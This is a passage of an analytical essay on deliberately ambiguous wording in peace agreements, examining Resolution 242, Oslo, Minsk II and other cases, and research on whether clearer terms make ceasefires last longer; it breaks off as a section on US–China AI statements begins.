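The talks that began at Oslo rested on an older ambiguity, the missing "the" before "territories" in the English text of *Resolution 242 (1967)*. The French text includes the article, because the *des* in *des territoires occupés* is a contraction of *de* and *les*. The UN Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously in November 1967, five months after Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem, the Gaza Strip, the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights. The resolution pairs Israel's withdrawal with the right of every state in the area to live within "secure and recognized boundaries".

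In *Understanding UN Security Council Resolution 242*, the Israeli lawyer Meir Rosenne (2012) calls the French text of the resolution a mistranslation. He thinks the English text should prevail because the Council voted on a British draft written in English. He adds that the Soviet Union proposed a withdrawal to the prewar lines and failed to get it, and that the resolution would not have needed to mention secure boundaries if Israel had to return to the old ones.

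The British lawyer John McHugo, in *Resolution 242* (2002), argues that the English text also requires a full withdrawal. He compares it to a sign saying that dogs must be on a lead near ponds in the park, which applies to every pond even though "ponds" has no "all" or "the" before it. The resolution's preamble also calls the acquisition of territory by war inadmissible. By McHugo's count, ten of the Council's fifteen members indicated in the debate that Israel had to leave all the territory it had taken, though four did so only by implication. None of the other five contradicted them.

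Lord Caradon left out the word "the" on purpose, but may have done so reluctantly. According to Israel's ambassador at the time, Caradon tried to insert it and backed down under American and Israeli pressure. He reassured Arab diplomats that the phrase covered all the territories anyway. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, also wanted "in the recent conflict" removed because he thought it turned the sentence into a "mathematically precise formula" for restoring the prewar map, but the words stayed in. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the Council that the text meant all the territories, but Rosenne quotes him as conceding afterward that it left "much leeway for different interpretations".

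McHugo seems to have the stronger argument about the debate, but the effort that governments put into two short words suggests they did not think the meaning was obvious. Both readings allow the parties to agree on a new border, but they differ on who has to make concessions to get it. If Israel must return everything, it has to offer something for any land it keeps, whereas if it must return only some, the Palestinians have to bargain for each part.

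### What the Declaration of Principles postponed

Resolution 242 refers to the Palestinians only as an unnamed part of "the refugee problem". Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) nevertheless made the resolution the basis of a permanent settlement in the Declaration of Principles, which they negotiated secretly in Norway and signed in Washington on September 13, 1993. Albright and Vorontsov (1993) sent the Declaration to the UN in *Letter dated 8 October 1993 from the Permanent Representatives*, on behalf of the United States and Russia, which had witnessed the signing.

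The declaration provided for an elected Palestinian council to govern parts of daily life in the West Bank and Gaza for up to five years. It left the main disputes, which diplomats usually call final-status issues, to later talks on what it called permanent status. Article V lists Jerusalem, refugees, settlements (Israeli communities built on land captured in 1967), security arrangements, borders and relations with neighboring countries.

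The five years would begin when Israeli forces left Gaza and the area around Jericho, which they did in May 1994. Talks on the postponed issues had to start within two years, and the whole process was due to end by May 4, 1999. The declaration had no provision for missing that deadline.

Even the size of the first withdrawal was open to dispute, because the declaration did not define "the Jericho area". In an account published by the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, an Israeli participant recalls PLO chairman Yasser Arafat telling him that Palestinian territory would stretch from the Sea of Galilee to Ein Gedi on the Dead Sea. When the Israeli said he had never heard of this demand, Arafat asked whether the Israeli thought he would have signed otherwise. The story comes from one side only, and Arafat may have been bargaining.

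Disputes about the text would go to a joint committee. If the committee could not resolve them, the parties could try conciliation or arbitration, but only if both agreed, so either one could prevent a ruling.

### Two readings of "status"

Under Article V of the declaration, agreements for the interim period should not prejudice the outcome of the final talks. This protected both sides from the effect of the agreements they signed, but not from the effect of construction. The Antarctic Treaty has a rule that new acts create no rights, but the declaration has no equivalent and does not explicitly ban expanding settlements.

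A longer agreement of September 1995, often called Oslo II, came closer to one. It provides that neither party gives up any existing right or claim by signing. The next clause, quoted in the PLO Negotiations Affairs Department's *Colonies and the Signed Agreements*, bars both parties from taking "any step that will change the status" of the West Bank and the Gaza Strip until the final talks are over.

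The PLO reads the clause against changing the territory's "status" as ruling out settlement building, because settlements and the roads that serve them cut the territory into pieces. The Israeli Foreign Ministry's *Israeli Settlements and International Law* maintains that the agreements contain "no prohibition on the building or expansion of settlements". Israel takes "status" to mean legal status, which could change if Israel annexed the land or the Palestinians declared a state. On this view, building new houses does not breach the clause.

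Each reading has some support. The negotiators put settlements on the list of postponed issues and left them under Israeli control, and they could have written a freeze if they had agreed on one. But both sides had also promised to preserve the integrity of the West Bank and Gaza as a single territorial unit, and that promise would mean little if one of them could fill the land with its own towns. *30 Years After Oslo* (2023), by Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes settlements, treats the accords as plainly prohibiting new ones, but the text is not that clear.

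The American position also shifted. In July 1996 President Bill Clinton said settlements were for the parties to decide toward the end of the talks, and urged them to do nothing that would hurt the chances of peace. By January 2001, according to a chronology by the advocacy group Churches for Middle East Peace, he was calling continued construction "inconsistent with the Oslo commitment".

### Building during the interim

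Peace Now's *Israeli Settler Population Since 1967* (2017), which leaves out East Jerusalem, gives 116,300 settlers for 1993 and 198,300 for 2000, an increase of about 70 percent. Israel's whole population grew by about 20 percent over the same period. The 1993 figure includes 6,234 people in Gaza, according to another Peace Now post. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics' *Number of Settlers in the Israeli Settlements in the West Bank*, which includes East Jerusalem but not Gaza, gives 268,756 for 1993 and 379,099 for 2000. That rise is smaller, at 41 percent, because the Jerusalem neighborhoods were older and grew more slowly.

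Peace Now's figures suggest that Oslo had little effect on how fast the settler population grew. It grew by about 11,500 a year in the three years before the end of 1993 and by about 11,700 a year in the seven years after. Peace Now concludes that the settlements thrived after Oslo, but its figures support a more modest claim.

Israeli governments of both main parties allowed settlement building. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, who signed the accords, froze most construction, and growth fell to 5 percent in 1995. An Israeli extremist assassinated him that November, and Benjamin Netanyahu's government lifted the freeze after he won the May 1996 election. MERIP's *Settlement Expansion Update* (1996) reported Netanyahu's view that Oslo's wording was loose enough to permit this. Even his Labor successor, Ehud Barak, who wanted a final agreement, allowed builders to start 2,830 homes in about a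 year. *Facts on the Ground Since the Oslo Agreement, September 1993* counts 17,190 homes begun between the signing and July 2000, compared with 32,750 that existed at the signing.

Some of the construction followed from carrying out the accords. When the army left Palestinian cities, Israel built bypass roads so that settlers would not have to drive through the cities. Peace Now reports more than 100 kilometers of new road in the West Bank in 1995 alone. The roads made commuting to Jerusalem and Tel Aviv quicker and safer, and made the settlements more attractive to families with no ideological reason to live there.

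All this changed the issues the negotiators had postponed. Settlements were one of those issues, and their location also affected the borders, the future of Jerusalem and the army's deployment. A complete withdrawal would have meant moving about 116,000 people in 1993 and about 198,000 by 2000, when they had more voters and politicians to speak for them. The earlier invented example assumed that each side's share of the benefits would stay fixed while the claim was open. Here the stronger side could increase its share by waiting, and the weaker side had less to negotiate over each year.

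### Camp David and the uprising

The deadline of May 4, 1999, passed without an agreement, as the Center for Israel Education notes. Clinton brought Barak and Arafat to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, in July 2000. They had two weeks to settle almost everything on the list, including Jerusalem, which Israeli and Palestinian leaders had hardly discussed with each other before.

Barak offered more than any previous Israeli prime minister. He made most of his proposals orally and through the Americans, so accounts of their extent still differ. According to Churches for Middle East Peace, he insisted on keeping 69 settlements. The two readings of Resolution 242 affected how each side saw the offer. The Palestinians considered the whole West Bank and Gaza theirs under the resolution, and thought they had already made their great concession by accepting Israel within its prewar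 lines. To them, the land under those settlements was a further loss. Many Israelis saw the rest of the West Bank as land Barak was giving away.

The summit failed, and Clinton publicly put most of the blame on Arafat. Robert Malley, one of Clinton's advisers there, later argued that all three leaders had made serious mistakes. On September 28, Ariel Sharon, Israel's opposition leader, visited the Jerusalem hilltop that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims the Noble Sanctuary. Protests the next day grew into the second intifada, an uprising that lasted more than four years. Negotiators kept meeting as it spread. In December Clinton proposed a Palestinian state on 94 to 96 percent of the West Bank, with some Israeli land in compensation, and talks in the Egyptian resort of Taba in January narrowed the two sides' differences. Barak then lost an election to Sharon, and the talks did not resume.

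### Was the wording to blame?

Critics at the time blamed the drafting. *Ambiguity, Coping and Governance* (2000), a book review in Middle East Quarterly, summarizes their complaint that ambiguity lets leaders sell an agreement to their people and then go back on it. The book's author, Ira Sharkansky, is more sympathetic to ambiguity and would have left Jerusalem out of any deal. But he observes that Rabin and his foreign minister, Shimon Peres, took the easiest steps and left the harder ones to later governments.

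Others hold that violence destroyed the process and that better wording would not have saved it. In February 1994 a settler killed 29 Muslims at prayer in Hebron. Hamas, an Islamist movement that rejected the accords, began a series of suicide bombings in Israel that April. Four bombings in early 1996 killed about 60 people, and Netanyahu defeated Peres that May by less than one percentage point. The people behind these attacks opposed any compromise, however precisely negotiators worded it. Many Israelis also came to believe that Arafat tolerated or encouraged terrorism. Palestinians similarly accused Israel of bad faith. *1993-2013 the destruction of hope*, an article on the campaign site Jews for Justice for Palestinians, portrays Netanyahu as a man who pretends to negotiate the division of a pizza while he keeps eating it. It also calls the failure to ban settlement growth the accords'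 chief fault.

Violence is a good explanation for the changes of government and much of the lost trust, but not for the settlement building, which continued under both Labor and Likud, in quiet years and violent ones. A written freeze on building might well not have rescued Oslo. Rabin might have refused to sign one, and a later prime minister might have broken it. But with a ban in writing, both publics would at least have known what counted as a breach. In 2001 an international committee under George Mitchell, who had chaired the talks in Belfast, found no evidence that the Palestinian leadership had planned the uprising, and did not think Sharon's visit had caused it. The committee asked the Palestinian Authority to make a full effort against terrorism and asked Israel to freeze all settlement building, including homes for growing families.

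Israel did not adopt such a freeze. By 2023 Peace Now counted about 465,000 settlers in the West Bank outside East Jerusalem. According to the Middle East Institute's *West Bank Settlements Backgrounder* (2026), the PLO holds that the settlements are illegal and prevent a mostly contiguous Palestinian state.

### Minsk II and the order of the steps

The Minsk agreements dealt with an ongoing war. After protesters drove Ukraine's president from power in February 2014, Russia annexed Crimea, and Russian-backed armed groups seized towns in the Donbas, the eastern industrial region of Donetsk and Luhansk. They proclaimed two "people's republics". Ukraine's army had nearly defeated them by August, when Russian troops crossed the border and destroyed a Ukrainian force at Ilovaisk. A first agreement followed in Minsk, the capital of Belarus, on September 5, but the ceasefire did not hold.

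The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, François Hollande, brokered a second agreement, Minsk II, on February 12, 2015, while Ukrainian troops were losing the town of Debaltseve. The Security Council endorsed it five days later in *Resolution 2202 (2015)*, which prints the text. Most of its thirteen points concern the ceasefire, prisoners, aid and similar matters. Five of them caused most of the trouble that followed:

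- Point 4 requires talks on local elections in the separatist areas, beginning on "day 1" of the withdrawal of heavy weapons.
- Point 9 returns the border with Russia to Ukrainian control. The process starts the day after the local elections and ends after a full political settlement, on condition that Ukraine has carried out point 11 in agreement with the areas' representatives.
- Point 10 requires "all foreign armed formations" and mercenaries to leave Ukraine, and illegal groups to disarm. It has no date.
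- Point 11 requires a new constitution by the end of 2015 with "decentralization as a key element", and a permanent law giving the areas special status.
- Point 12 requires elections that meet the standards of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the body that monitored the ceasefire.

Duncan Allan (2020) explains in *The Minsk Conundrum* that Ukraine held that the ceasefire and the departure of Russian forces should come first, followed by control of the border, free elections and a limited transfer of powers. Ukraine could cite point 10, which is unconditional, and point 12, because an election held under occupation would hardly meet OSCE standards.

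Moscow wanted the political steps first. Ukraine would hold the elections, change its constitution and grant special status on terms the separatists accepted, and only then begin to regain control of the border. Point 9 explicitly puts the elections before the border, so on that question it supported Russia's order and contradicted Ukraine's. The agreement was still ambiguous because it also required a withdrawal without setting a date, and elections to a standard that the separatist areas could not meet while foreign troops remained.

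Neither government could safely go first. If Ukraine held elections under separatist control, the winners would gain legal standing, their own police and a veto over the return of the border, and Russia might still keep its forces in place. If Russia withdrew and gave up control of the border, it could no longer resupply the separatists, and Ukraine's army might defeat them, as it had nearly done in August 2014. Ukraine's parliament could also refuse to pass the special-status law. This is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. A clearer timetable would not have solved it, because no outside power was prepared to force either side to complete the exchange.

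Russia also avoided appearing in the text as a party to the war. Its ambassador signed, but the thirteen points do not mention Russia. Because Russia denied having troops in the Donbas, it could say that point 10 did not concern it. In a separate declaration, President Vladimir Putin and the other leaders promised to use "their influence on relevant parties", much the same duty that Sinn Féin had accepted over the IRA's weapons.

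### What "decentralization" meant

A note to Minsk II lists what special status would include: an amnesty, language rights, a say in appointing prosecutors and judges, local police units, and cross-border cooperation with Russian districts. Kyiv could not cut short the terms of the areas' elected councils.

Putin told reporters on February 17 that Kyiv had agreed to a deep constitutional reform, "however it's called: decentralization, autonomization, federalization". In May the separatists published further demands, which Allan says Putin's aide Vladislav Surkov had coordinated. They wanted the power to make agreements with foreign states and regulate the border, and a constitutional clause making Ukraine neutral. Ukrainian leaders used "decentralization" to mean a nationwide reform that gave local councils more authority. A draft that President Volodymyr Zelensky's government sent to parliament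 in 2019 would have given the Donbas no special constitutional status.

Public opposition limited what Ukraine's leaders could concede. When parliament took up a constitutional amendment on August 31, 2015, riots outside killed four members of the security forces, though the draft did not even refer to special status. Foreign mediators then tried to settle the order of the steps. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Germany's foreign minister, proposed that special status take effect provisionally on election day and become permanent if the OSCE judged the vote broadly free and fair. This linked special status to the election but did not settle whose soldiers would be in the streets on election day. Zelensky signed a version in autumn 2019, faced a furious reaction and promised not to hold elections while Russian troops remained.

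### From recognition to invasion

Russia massed troops around Ukraine in 2021. On February 21, 2022, Putin recognized the two republics as independent states, and the next day he said that the Minsk agreements no longer existed. Until then, both sides had agreed on paper that the areas would return to Ukraine. The full-scale invasion began on February 24.

Merkel told a German newspaper that December that the 2014 agreement had been an attempt to give Ukraine time, and that Ukraine had used that time to become stronger. Hollande agreed with her. Both were defending a policy that the invasion had discredited, so their account may be more accurate about its effect than about their intentions. Ukraine did have a far better army in 2022 than in 2015. UN monitors recorded 2,084 civilian deaths from the conflict in 2014 and 25 in 2021, so the agreements also seem to have saved many lives, although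 the fighting never stopped completely.

Russia also used the time to rebuild its forces and prepare its economy for sanctions. The delay may have made war more likely, because a state that expects its rival to grow stronger has a reason to attack early, and Putin could see Ukraine arming and moving closer to the West. He cited Merkel's remark as proof that Western governments had never meant to carry out the agreement.

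The political scientist Mikhail Troitskiy counted Minsk among "constructively ambiguous" compromises. In a chapter previewed by PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, he argues that ambiguity can help negotiators close a deal and can even form the basis of a workable solution. Minsk II supports the first claim, since the parties probably would not have signed a more precise text during the battle for Debaltseve.

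Chatham House's *Why Minsk-2 cannot solve the Ukraine crisis* (2022), published in the month of the invasion, argues that no solution was available. Ukraine wanted to use the agreement to restore its sovereignty, Russia wanted to use it to cripple that sovereignty, and "There is no middle way". This is too strong as a general claim, because many sovereign states contain regions with their own police, languages and courts. The autonomy in Minsk II was a problem because Russia would have controlled the people exercising it. Russia's demand for neutrality is better evidence that the aims were incompatible, since it concerned the whole country's foreign policy. Russia returned to it in December 2021, when it asked NATO to rule out Ukrainian membership permanently. Minsk II does not mention NATO, so Ukraine could have carried out all thirteen points without meeting that demand.

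## What separates the arrangements that held from those that failed

Comparing the six disputes helps show how much the drafting mattered, but six are too few to settle the question. Minsk II might have failed under any wording, because Russia wanted things that no clause about the Donbas could give it. The Antarctic Treaty might have lasted even with a looser text, because there was so little to seize.

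### The cases side by side

The Good Friday Agreement has two rows in the table because the parties handled sovereignty and weapons so differently. The two formulas on Taiwan also have separate rows.

| Case | What was left open | Written down? | Conduct rules | Could acts in the interim change the outcome? | Deadline | Who could check | Shift in power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
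| Antarctica | Who owns the claimed sectors | Yes, a treaty | Exact | No, Article IV denies them any effect | None | Any voting member, by inspection | Large, but little to seize | In force since 1961 |
| Senkaku/Diaoyu | Who owns the islands | No, spoken remarks | None | Yes, patrols and arrests support a claim | None | Nobody | Large, toward China | Eroded; regular Chinese patrols since 2012 |
| US–China communiqués | Whether Washington accepts that Taiwan is part of China | Yes, three joint texts | Few and loose | Yes, through arms sales and military buildup | None | Nobody | Large, toward China | No war; limits on arms sales lapsed |
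| 1992 Consensus | Which government represents China | Letters, no joint text | None at first, exact in later agreements | Perhaps, through economic integration | None | Nobody | Large, toward Beijing | Useful until 2016, then talks stopped |
| Good Friday: sovereignty | Whether Northern Ireland stays in the UK | Yes | Exact on voting, loose on when to call a poll | Only by changing votes | None | Courts, in part | Slow, toward nationalists | In force; no poll yet |
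| Good Friday: weapons | Whether disarmament had to precede office | Yes | Loose | Yes, by taking office before the IRA disarmed | May 2000, missed | A commission that could not compel anyone | Voters moved to the DUP and Sinn Féin | Repeated suspensions; IRA disarmed in 2005 |
| Oslo | Borders, Jerusalem, settlements, refugees | Yes | Detailed, but unclear on settlements | Yes, through building | May 1999, missed | A joint committee; arbitration only by consent | Toward Israel | Talks failed; uprising from 2000 |
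| Minsk II | The order of the steps and the extent of autonomy | Yes | Loose | Yes, through elections and rearmament | End of 2015, missed | Monitors who could not assign blame | Both sides rearmed | Full-scale invasion in 2022 |

The last column mixes different kinds of success. No war has followed the US–China communiqués, but Washington abandoned the only limit it had accepted on its arms sales. Minsk II ended in full-scale war, yet far fewer civilians died in 2021 than in 2014. The table also has only eight rows and almost as many features, so a reader could find some support in it for nearly any theory.

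The parties missed all three deadlines in the table, while the arrangements that have lasted longest have none. But negotiators usually set a deadline because at least one side finds the present situation hard to bear, so a deadline may be more a sign of trouble than a cause of it.

### Exact rules about conduct

Vagueness about ownership may do little harm if the parties agree exactly on what each is allowed to do, as in Antarctica. Japan and China had no conduct rules, and they argued over whether an arrest, a purchase or a patrol broke their understanding.

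Northern Ireland is a closer comparison, because the same negotiators finished the passages on prisoners and weapons on the same day. The governments carried out the exact terms on prisoners fairly promptly, while the vague terms on weapons led to years of delay. Weapons were probably the harder issue anyway, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) interviewed officials involved in the Minsk talks and monitoring for *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, and report that the agreements were loose even about the ceasefire. The texts did not define the security zone by coordinates, and the monitors had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation. There was no procedure for revising the terms when deadlines passed, so the parties continued the process only as a formality.

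Loose rules hurt one side more than the other. Chatham House (2026) expects Russia to use any new ceasefire in Ukraine to rebuild its forces. European plans for a ceasefire mention a "Special Commission" to deal with breaches but do not specify who would do this work. Chatham House warns that this vagueness would make an agreement easier for Russia to manipulate.

Oslo complicates the case for exact rules, which help only when they cover the acts that could decide the postponed question. Much of Oslo was very detailed. The 1995 agreement even gave a figure for the yearly yield of an aquifer that Israelis and Palestinians share, 672 million cubic meters, according to *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries* by Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein. But whether Israel could expand settlements depended on the meaning of the word "status".

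The US–China communiqués fit this explanation worst. They contain few rules of conduct, and the loosely worded 1982 promise on arms sales did not last, but there has been no war.

### A status quo that both sides can tolerate

Antarctic claimants lost almost nothing by waiting. Taiwan governed itself while Beijing told its public that reunification was only delayed. After the soldiers left, a nationalist in Derry could live much as people did across the border. By contrast, Ukraine had lost control of its frontier in 2015, and its soldiers kept dying. During the Oslo years, Palestinians lived under occupation and Israelis under threat of bombings.

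This explanation fits most of the cases in the table, but the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands are a serious exception. The islands were empty in both 1978 and 2012, but by 2012 China had become strong enough to challenge Japan's control. How well each side tolerates the status quo therefore depends partly on what it could gain by breaking it, as in the earlier example of a shift in power.

The explanation also risks being circular, because any status quo is easy to call tolerable once it has lasted. Testing the explanation requires evidence from before the outcome was known, such as Zhou's 1971 ranking of Taiwan as a lesser danger than Vietnam and Korea. Such records are much scarcer for Oslo and Minsk.

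### Nothing to gain in the meantime

If acts in the interim cannot affect the final outcome, neither side has a reason to hurry. Antarctica is again the best example. By contrast, Israel could strengthen its position by building, and China and Japan could strengthen theirs by sending ships. In 2014, protesters in Taiwan feared that a trade agreement would gradually settle a question that the 1992 Consensus was supposed to leave open.

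Northern Ireland's border-poll rules suggest that an agreement doesn't have to make everything done in the interim irrelevant, as long as both sides can live with the acts that count. Events since 1998 can change Northern Ireland's future, but only by changing how people vote. Each community can campaign, have its say on the economy and wait for the electorate to shift, but neither gains anything by occupying ground.

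The US–China communiqués are the worst fit here too. The United States improved Taiwan's position with weapons, and China improved its own with ships and missiles. The arrangement presumably held because of deterrence, so the most admired example of diplomatic ambiguity is weak evidence for the value of careful drafting.

### Leaders who can keep two readings alive

A leader who signs an ambiguous text has to explain it at home, which is easiest when each public hears only its own side's reading. In 1979, American senators relied on the English word "acknowledges", while Chinese readers had *chengren* ("recognizes"). The KMT had a much harder time because its voters could hear Xi define the 1992 Consensus in their own language. In Ukraine, a constitutional amendment led to deadly riots even though it did not mention special status.

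The Good Friday Agreement fits this explanation worst. Unionist voters rejected Trimble's reading of the weapons passage once events had contradicted it. They turned to the DUP, which had walked out of the talks, but the agreement survived and the DUP later led its institutions. Voters had approved the agreement in a referendum, which may be why they punished the politicians but kept the settlement. Antarctica also fits poorly, since Article IV hardly needs two readings. Each government can show its citizens a clause saying that it has conceded nothing.

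Of the four explanations, interim acts account for the most failures, but this explanation works best when combined with the one about a tolerable status quo. If one side can keep improving its position, the other will find waiting harder each year. Neither explanation covers Taiwan without deterrence as an additional factor.

### Water between Israel and Jordan

The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan has the same kind of double meaning, but it concerns water, which engineers can measure. Jordan wanted Israel to recognize its water rights. Israel preferred fixed quantities because it feared that a right might grow with Jordan's needs. They agreed on the phrase "rightful allocation", which echoed the word "rights" while the treaty fixed the amount.

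Israel also refused to name the Sea of Galilee as the source of some of Jordan's water, because it did not accept that Jordan had any share in the lake. According to Fischhendler and colleagues, the drafters instead wrote that the water would come from the Jordan River just above a set of gates, and deliberately left "Jordan River" undefined.

Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that the negotiators chose ambiguous wording because power was unequal, the future was uncertain and concessions on sovereignty were hard to make. Some phrases let each government describe the treaty differently at home, which weakened domestic opposition. Others let the two countries change the allocation in a crisis without renegotiating.

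That room could also cause trouble. The treaty had no rule for sharing a shortage, and during the drought of 1999 Israel wanted to cut its deliveries. *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008), a companion article about how the parties carried out the treaty, concludes that clarifying a vague term becomes much harder when politics and water supplies are unstable. The parties then treat a question about water as a question about their whole relationship. A disagreement can stay manageable for some time, then pass a threshold and quickly become a conflict.

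A more recent quarrel follows this pattern. ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that Israel has linked renewing a deal for additional water partly to criticism of Israel by Jordan's foreign minister. That deal is separate from the ambiguous clauses of 1994, so the quarrel does not confirm Fischhendler's explanation. His two articles cover only one treaty, so they are better evidence of how ambiguity becomes harmful than of how often it does.

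### Do clearer terms last longer?

The 1996 Abidjan Accord between Sierra Leone's government and the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front collapsed within months. For *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements*, Foday-Musa interviewed 40 people about it in 2023, including former officials, rebels, mediators and members of the commission that was supposed to carry out the accord. He chose some for their knowledge, and earlier interviewees introduced him to others.

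More than 85 percent of respondents said that key sections were vague, and over 70 percent said that differing interpretations caused growing problems. A former peace monitor recalled that the government expected the rebels to disarm first, while the rebels expected political reform first. A similar dispute over sequence later arose over Minsk. More than 60 percent named people on either side, or elsewhere in the region, who had exploited the vagueness to sabotage the accord. Most also thought its monitoring was absent or useless, though the article reports the figure inconsistently. In one place, 78 percent is the share who gave either answer. In another, it is the share who said there was no monitoring, and a further 17 percent called it ineffective.

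These interviews help explain how the parties came to distrust each other, but they are weak evidence that vagueness caused the collapse. The interviewees were recalling the accord 27 years later, knowing it had failed, and Foday-Musa did not compare it with one that succeeded. They may also have remembered the text as vaguer than it was. His article lists the withdrawal of foreign forces among the clauses without a date, but the accord named the mercenary company Executive Outcomes and required it to leave five weeks after foreign monitors deployed.

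Larger studies can compare successes with failures. In *Peace Time*, first published in 2004, Fortna (2018) examined 48 ceasefires from wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997 to learn why some last for years and others barely begin. According to Charap and colleagues' summary, she found that more specific agreements lasted longer, even after she allowed for other provisions such as demilitarized zones. Formal agreements also outlasted informal ones.

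Fortna used an agreement's length to measure how specific it was, a crude method that would rank Oslo II far above the Antarctic Treaty. Her findings mostly concern conduct, such as where the ceasefire line runs and how far back the troops must stay. They support exact rules about conduct, but do not show that a ceasefire must settle who owns the land. The Korean armistice of 1953 set a detailed ceasefire line and left the country's political future to a later conference. That conference failed, but the war has not resumed.

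Other researchers doubt that the terms matter so much. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen used Fortna's data and found that good design cannot stop a government from returning to war if it expects to win better terms. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter expanded the data to 188 ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that an agreement's strength, on their combined measure, had no effect on how long peace lasted. The disagreement may come from different samples, but it is too large to treat Fortna's result as settled.

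Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, studied 50 ceasefires signed between 1989 and 2008. She measured each one's flexibility by counting how many of five features it had: two kinds of clause allowing amendments, a plan for further talks on the terms, a plan for talks on other issues, and no statement that the agreement was binding. Each additional feature raised the risk of a violation at any given time by 32 percent, counting from the signing, or by 46 percent, counting from the day the ceasefire took effect. The first estimate is statistically weak, but the second is fairly strong.

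Park argues that planned talks give each side a reason to fight for a better position before the talks begin. This fits Oslo, which scheduled talks on its final-status issues, and it may help explain why Antarctica has done well without any plan for a final settlement. But flexibility is different from ambiguity, since a clause can state clearly that the parties will negotiate later. Park also counted the first confirmed violence by a signatory as a violation. By that standard, Minsk II failed almost immediately, even if it saved lives.

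Timing mattered at least as much as flexibility in her data. Ceasefires signed after a war had ended had a risk of failure 62 to 69 percent lower than the others. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty and the Shanghai Communiqué were also not fighting each other when they reached agreement, while the negotiators of Minsk II worked during a battle.

### Giving the disagreement a home

Some scholars think these agreements should not be judged by whether they resolve the dispute. In *Peace in Political Unsettlement*, Pospisil (2019) uses the term "formalised political unsettlement", which he developed with Christine Bell. It describes an agreement that leaves the central dispute unresolved but moves it into political institutions, where the parties can continue it without fighting. The sovereignty provisions of the Good Friday Agreement are a clear example.

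Britain's development ministry had funded the Edinburgh team to find out how outsiders could promote inclusive settlements. The researchers built a database of about 1,600 peace agreements made since 1990, and came to think that "settlement" was too optimistic a term for what they saw. Their idea helps correct the assumption that an unresolved dispute is a failed peace, but it is descriptive and does not by itself predict which arrangements will last.

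*Agonistic peace agreements?* (Strömbom, Bramsen and Stein, 2022) compares how much room three agreements left for continued, nonviolent disagreement. Colombia's 2016 agreement with the FARC guerrillas left the most. It gave the former rebels seats in Congress, promised political parties a television channel and committed the government to talking with protesters. The Good Friday Agreement left less, and the Oslo Accords left little, with no forum where the public could contest what the leaders had agreed. The ranking is consistent with the Good Friday Agreement having outlasted Oslo, but the paper uses three very different agreements to illustrate a method and does not test what makes peace last.

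Pehar sees an ambiguous agreement as an invitation to dialogue. Visoka, in *Agreements on Normalisation and Statehood*, accepts that vague language about sovereignty is sometimes necessary, but warns that it can start a second round of conflict over what the agreement means. The cases suggest that either can happen, and that having a forum for talks does not determine which. The Antarctic parties meet every year, and their arrangement has held. But Oslo had a joint committee, and Russian and Ukrainian officers served together on a commission from 2015 to 2017, and both of those arrangements failed. Fortna found that peace lasted longer where the former enemies had joint commissions, but that another war was more likely where mediated talks were still going on.

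### Hard disputes attract vague texts

Negotiators rarely choose a vague sentence when both sides would sign a clear one. Vague texts are therefore more common in the hardest disputes, which are also the most likely to end badly. This can make it misleading to compare the outcomes of vague and clear texts, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are 100 disputes, half easy and half hard. Peace lasts in 80 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones, however the parties word their agreement. In the easy disputes, 40 pairs of governments sign clear texts and 10 sign vague ones. In the hard disputes, 10 pairs sign clear texts and 40 sign vague ones. Peace then lasts after 35 of the 50 clear agreements, or 70 percent, but after only 20 of the 50 vague ones, or 40 percent. Vagueness has no effect in this example, but it looks harmful because most of the vague agreements were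 signed in hard disputes.

Fame can bias the record in the other direction, making vague agreements look more successful than they were. If historians write about all 20 of the vague agreements that lasted but only 10 of the 30 that failed, readers will see a success rate of 67 percent instead of the true 40 percent. Diplomats tend to remember the Shanghai Communiqué, while hardly anyone studies formulas that broke down in a month. The six disputes here are all well known, so this sample has the same problem.

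It may also be wrong to compare vague agreements with clear ones, because in many hard disputes the realistic alternative to a vague text is no text. If only 10 percent of the hard disputes would have stayed peaceful without an agreement, peace would have held in 4 of the 40 that had vague texts, instead of the 12 in which it did.

Estimates of how well conduct rules work may be biased in a different way. Fortna found that states usually put more effort into building peace after the wars that make it most difficult. Demilitarized zones and monitors would then also be common in hard disputes, and a raw comparison would make them look less useful than they are. Hard disputes could easily produce agreements that are vague about ownership and strict about conduct, so a single clarity score for each agreement would mix two opposite effects.

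A fair test would start with a list of disputes, including those that never produced an agreement. Researchers would rate how hard each dispute was before negotiations began, using past wars, the number of inhabitants and the military balance. They would then score the clauses on ownership and on conduct separately, without knowing how the case turned out. They would record war, smaller violations and the end of talks as different outcomes, over the same number of years for every case.

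There may be too few cases for such a test. Charap and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the agreements in the Edinburgh database from 1990 to 2018 concern conflicts between states. Comparing clauses within one agreement, such as those on prisoners and weapons in the Belfast Agreement, at least keeps the parties and the date the same. Negotiating records can also help, because they sometimes show which clearer sentences were available and who refused them. Kissinger's drafts of October 1971 do this for Taiwan, and they suggest that one side would not have signed the communiqué without the vague sentence.

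## Ambiguous wording in US–China and multilateral AI statements

Since 2024 the United States and China have made several matching announcements about AI, most of them only a sentence or two long. They concern narrow matters, such as who decides to use nuclear weapons and how the two governments would warn each other about accidents, and they neither settle nor shelve the question of which country may build or control advanced AI. Kissinger's drafts are now public but the drafts of these announcements are not, so it is harder to tell whether a vague phrase was deliberate, careless or simply as much as the two sides could agree on. Often the best evidence is a clearer sentence that one of the governments accepted or refused elsewhere.

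### Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

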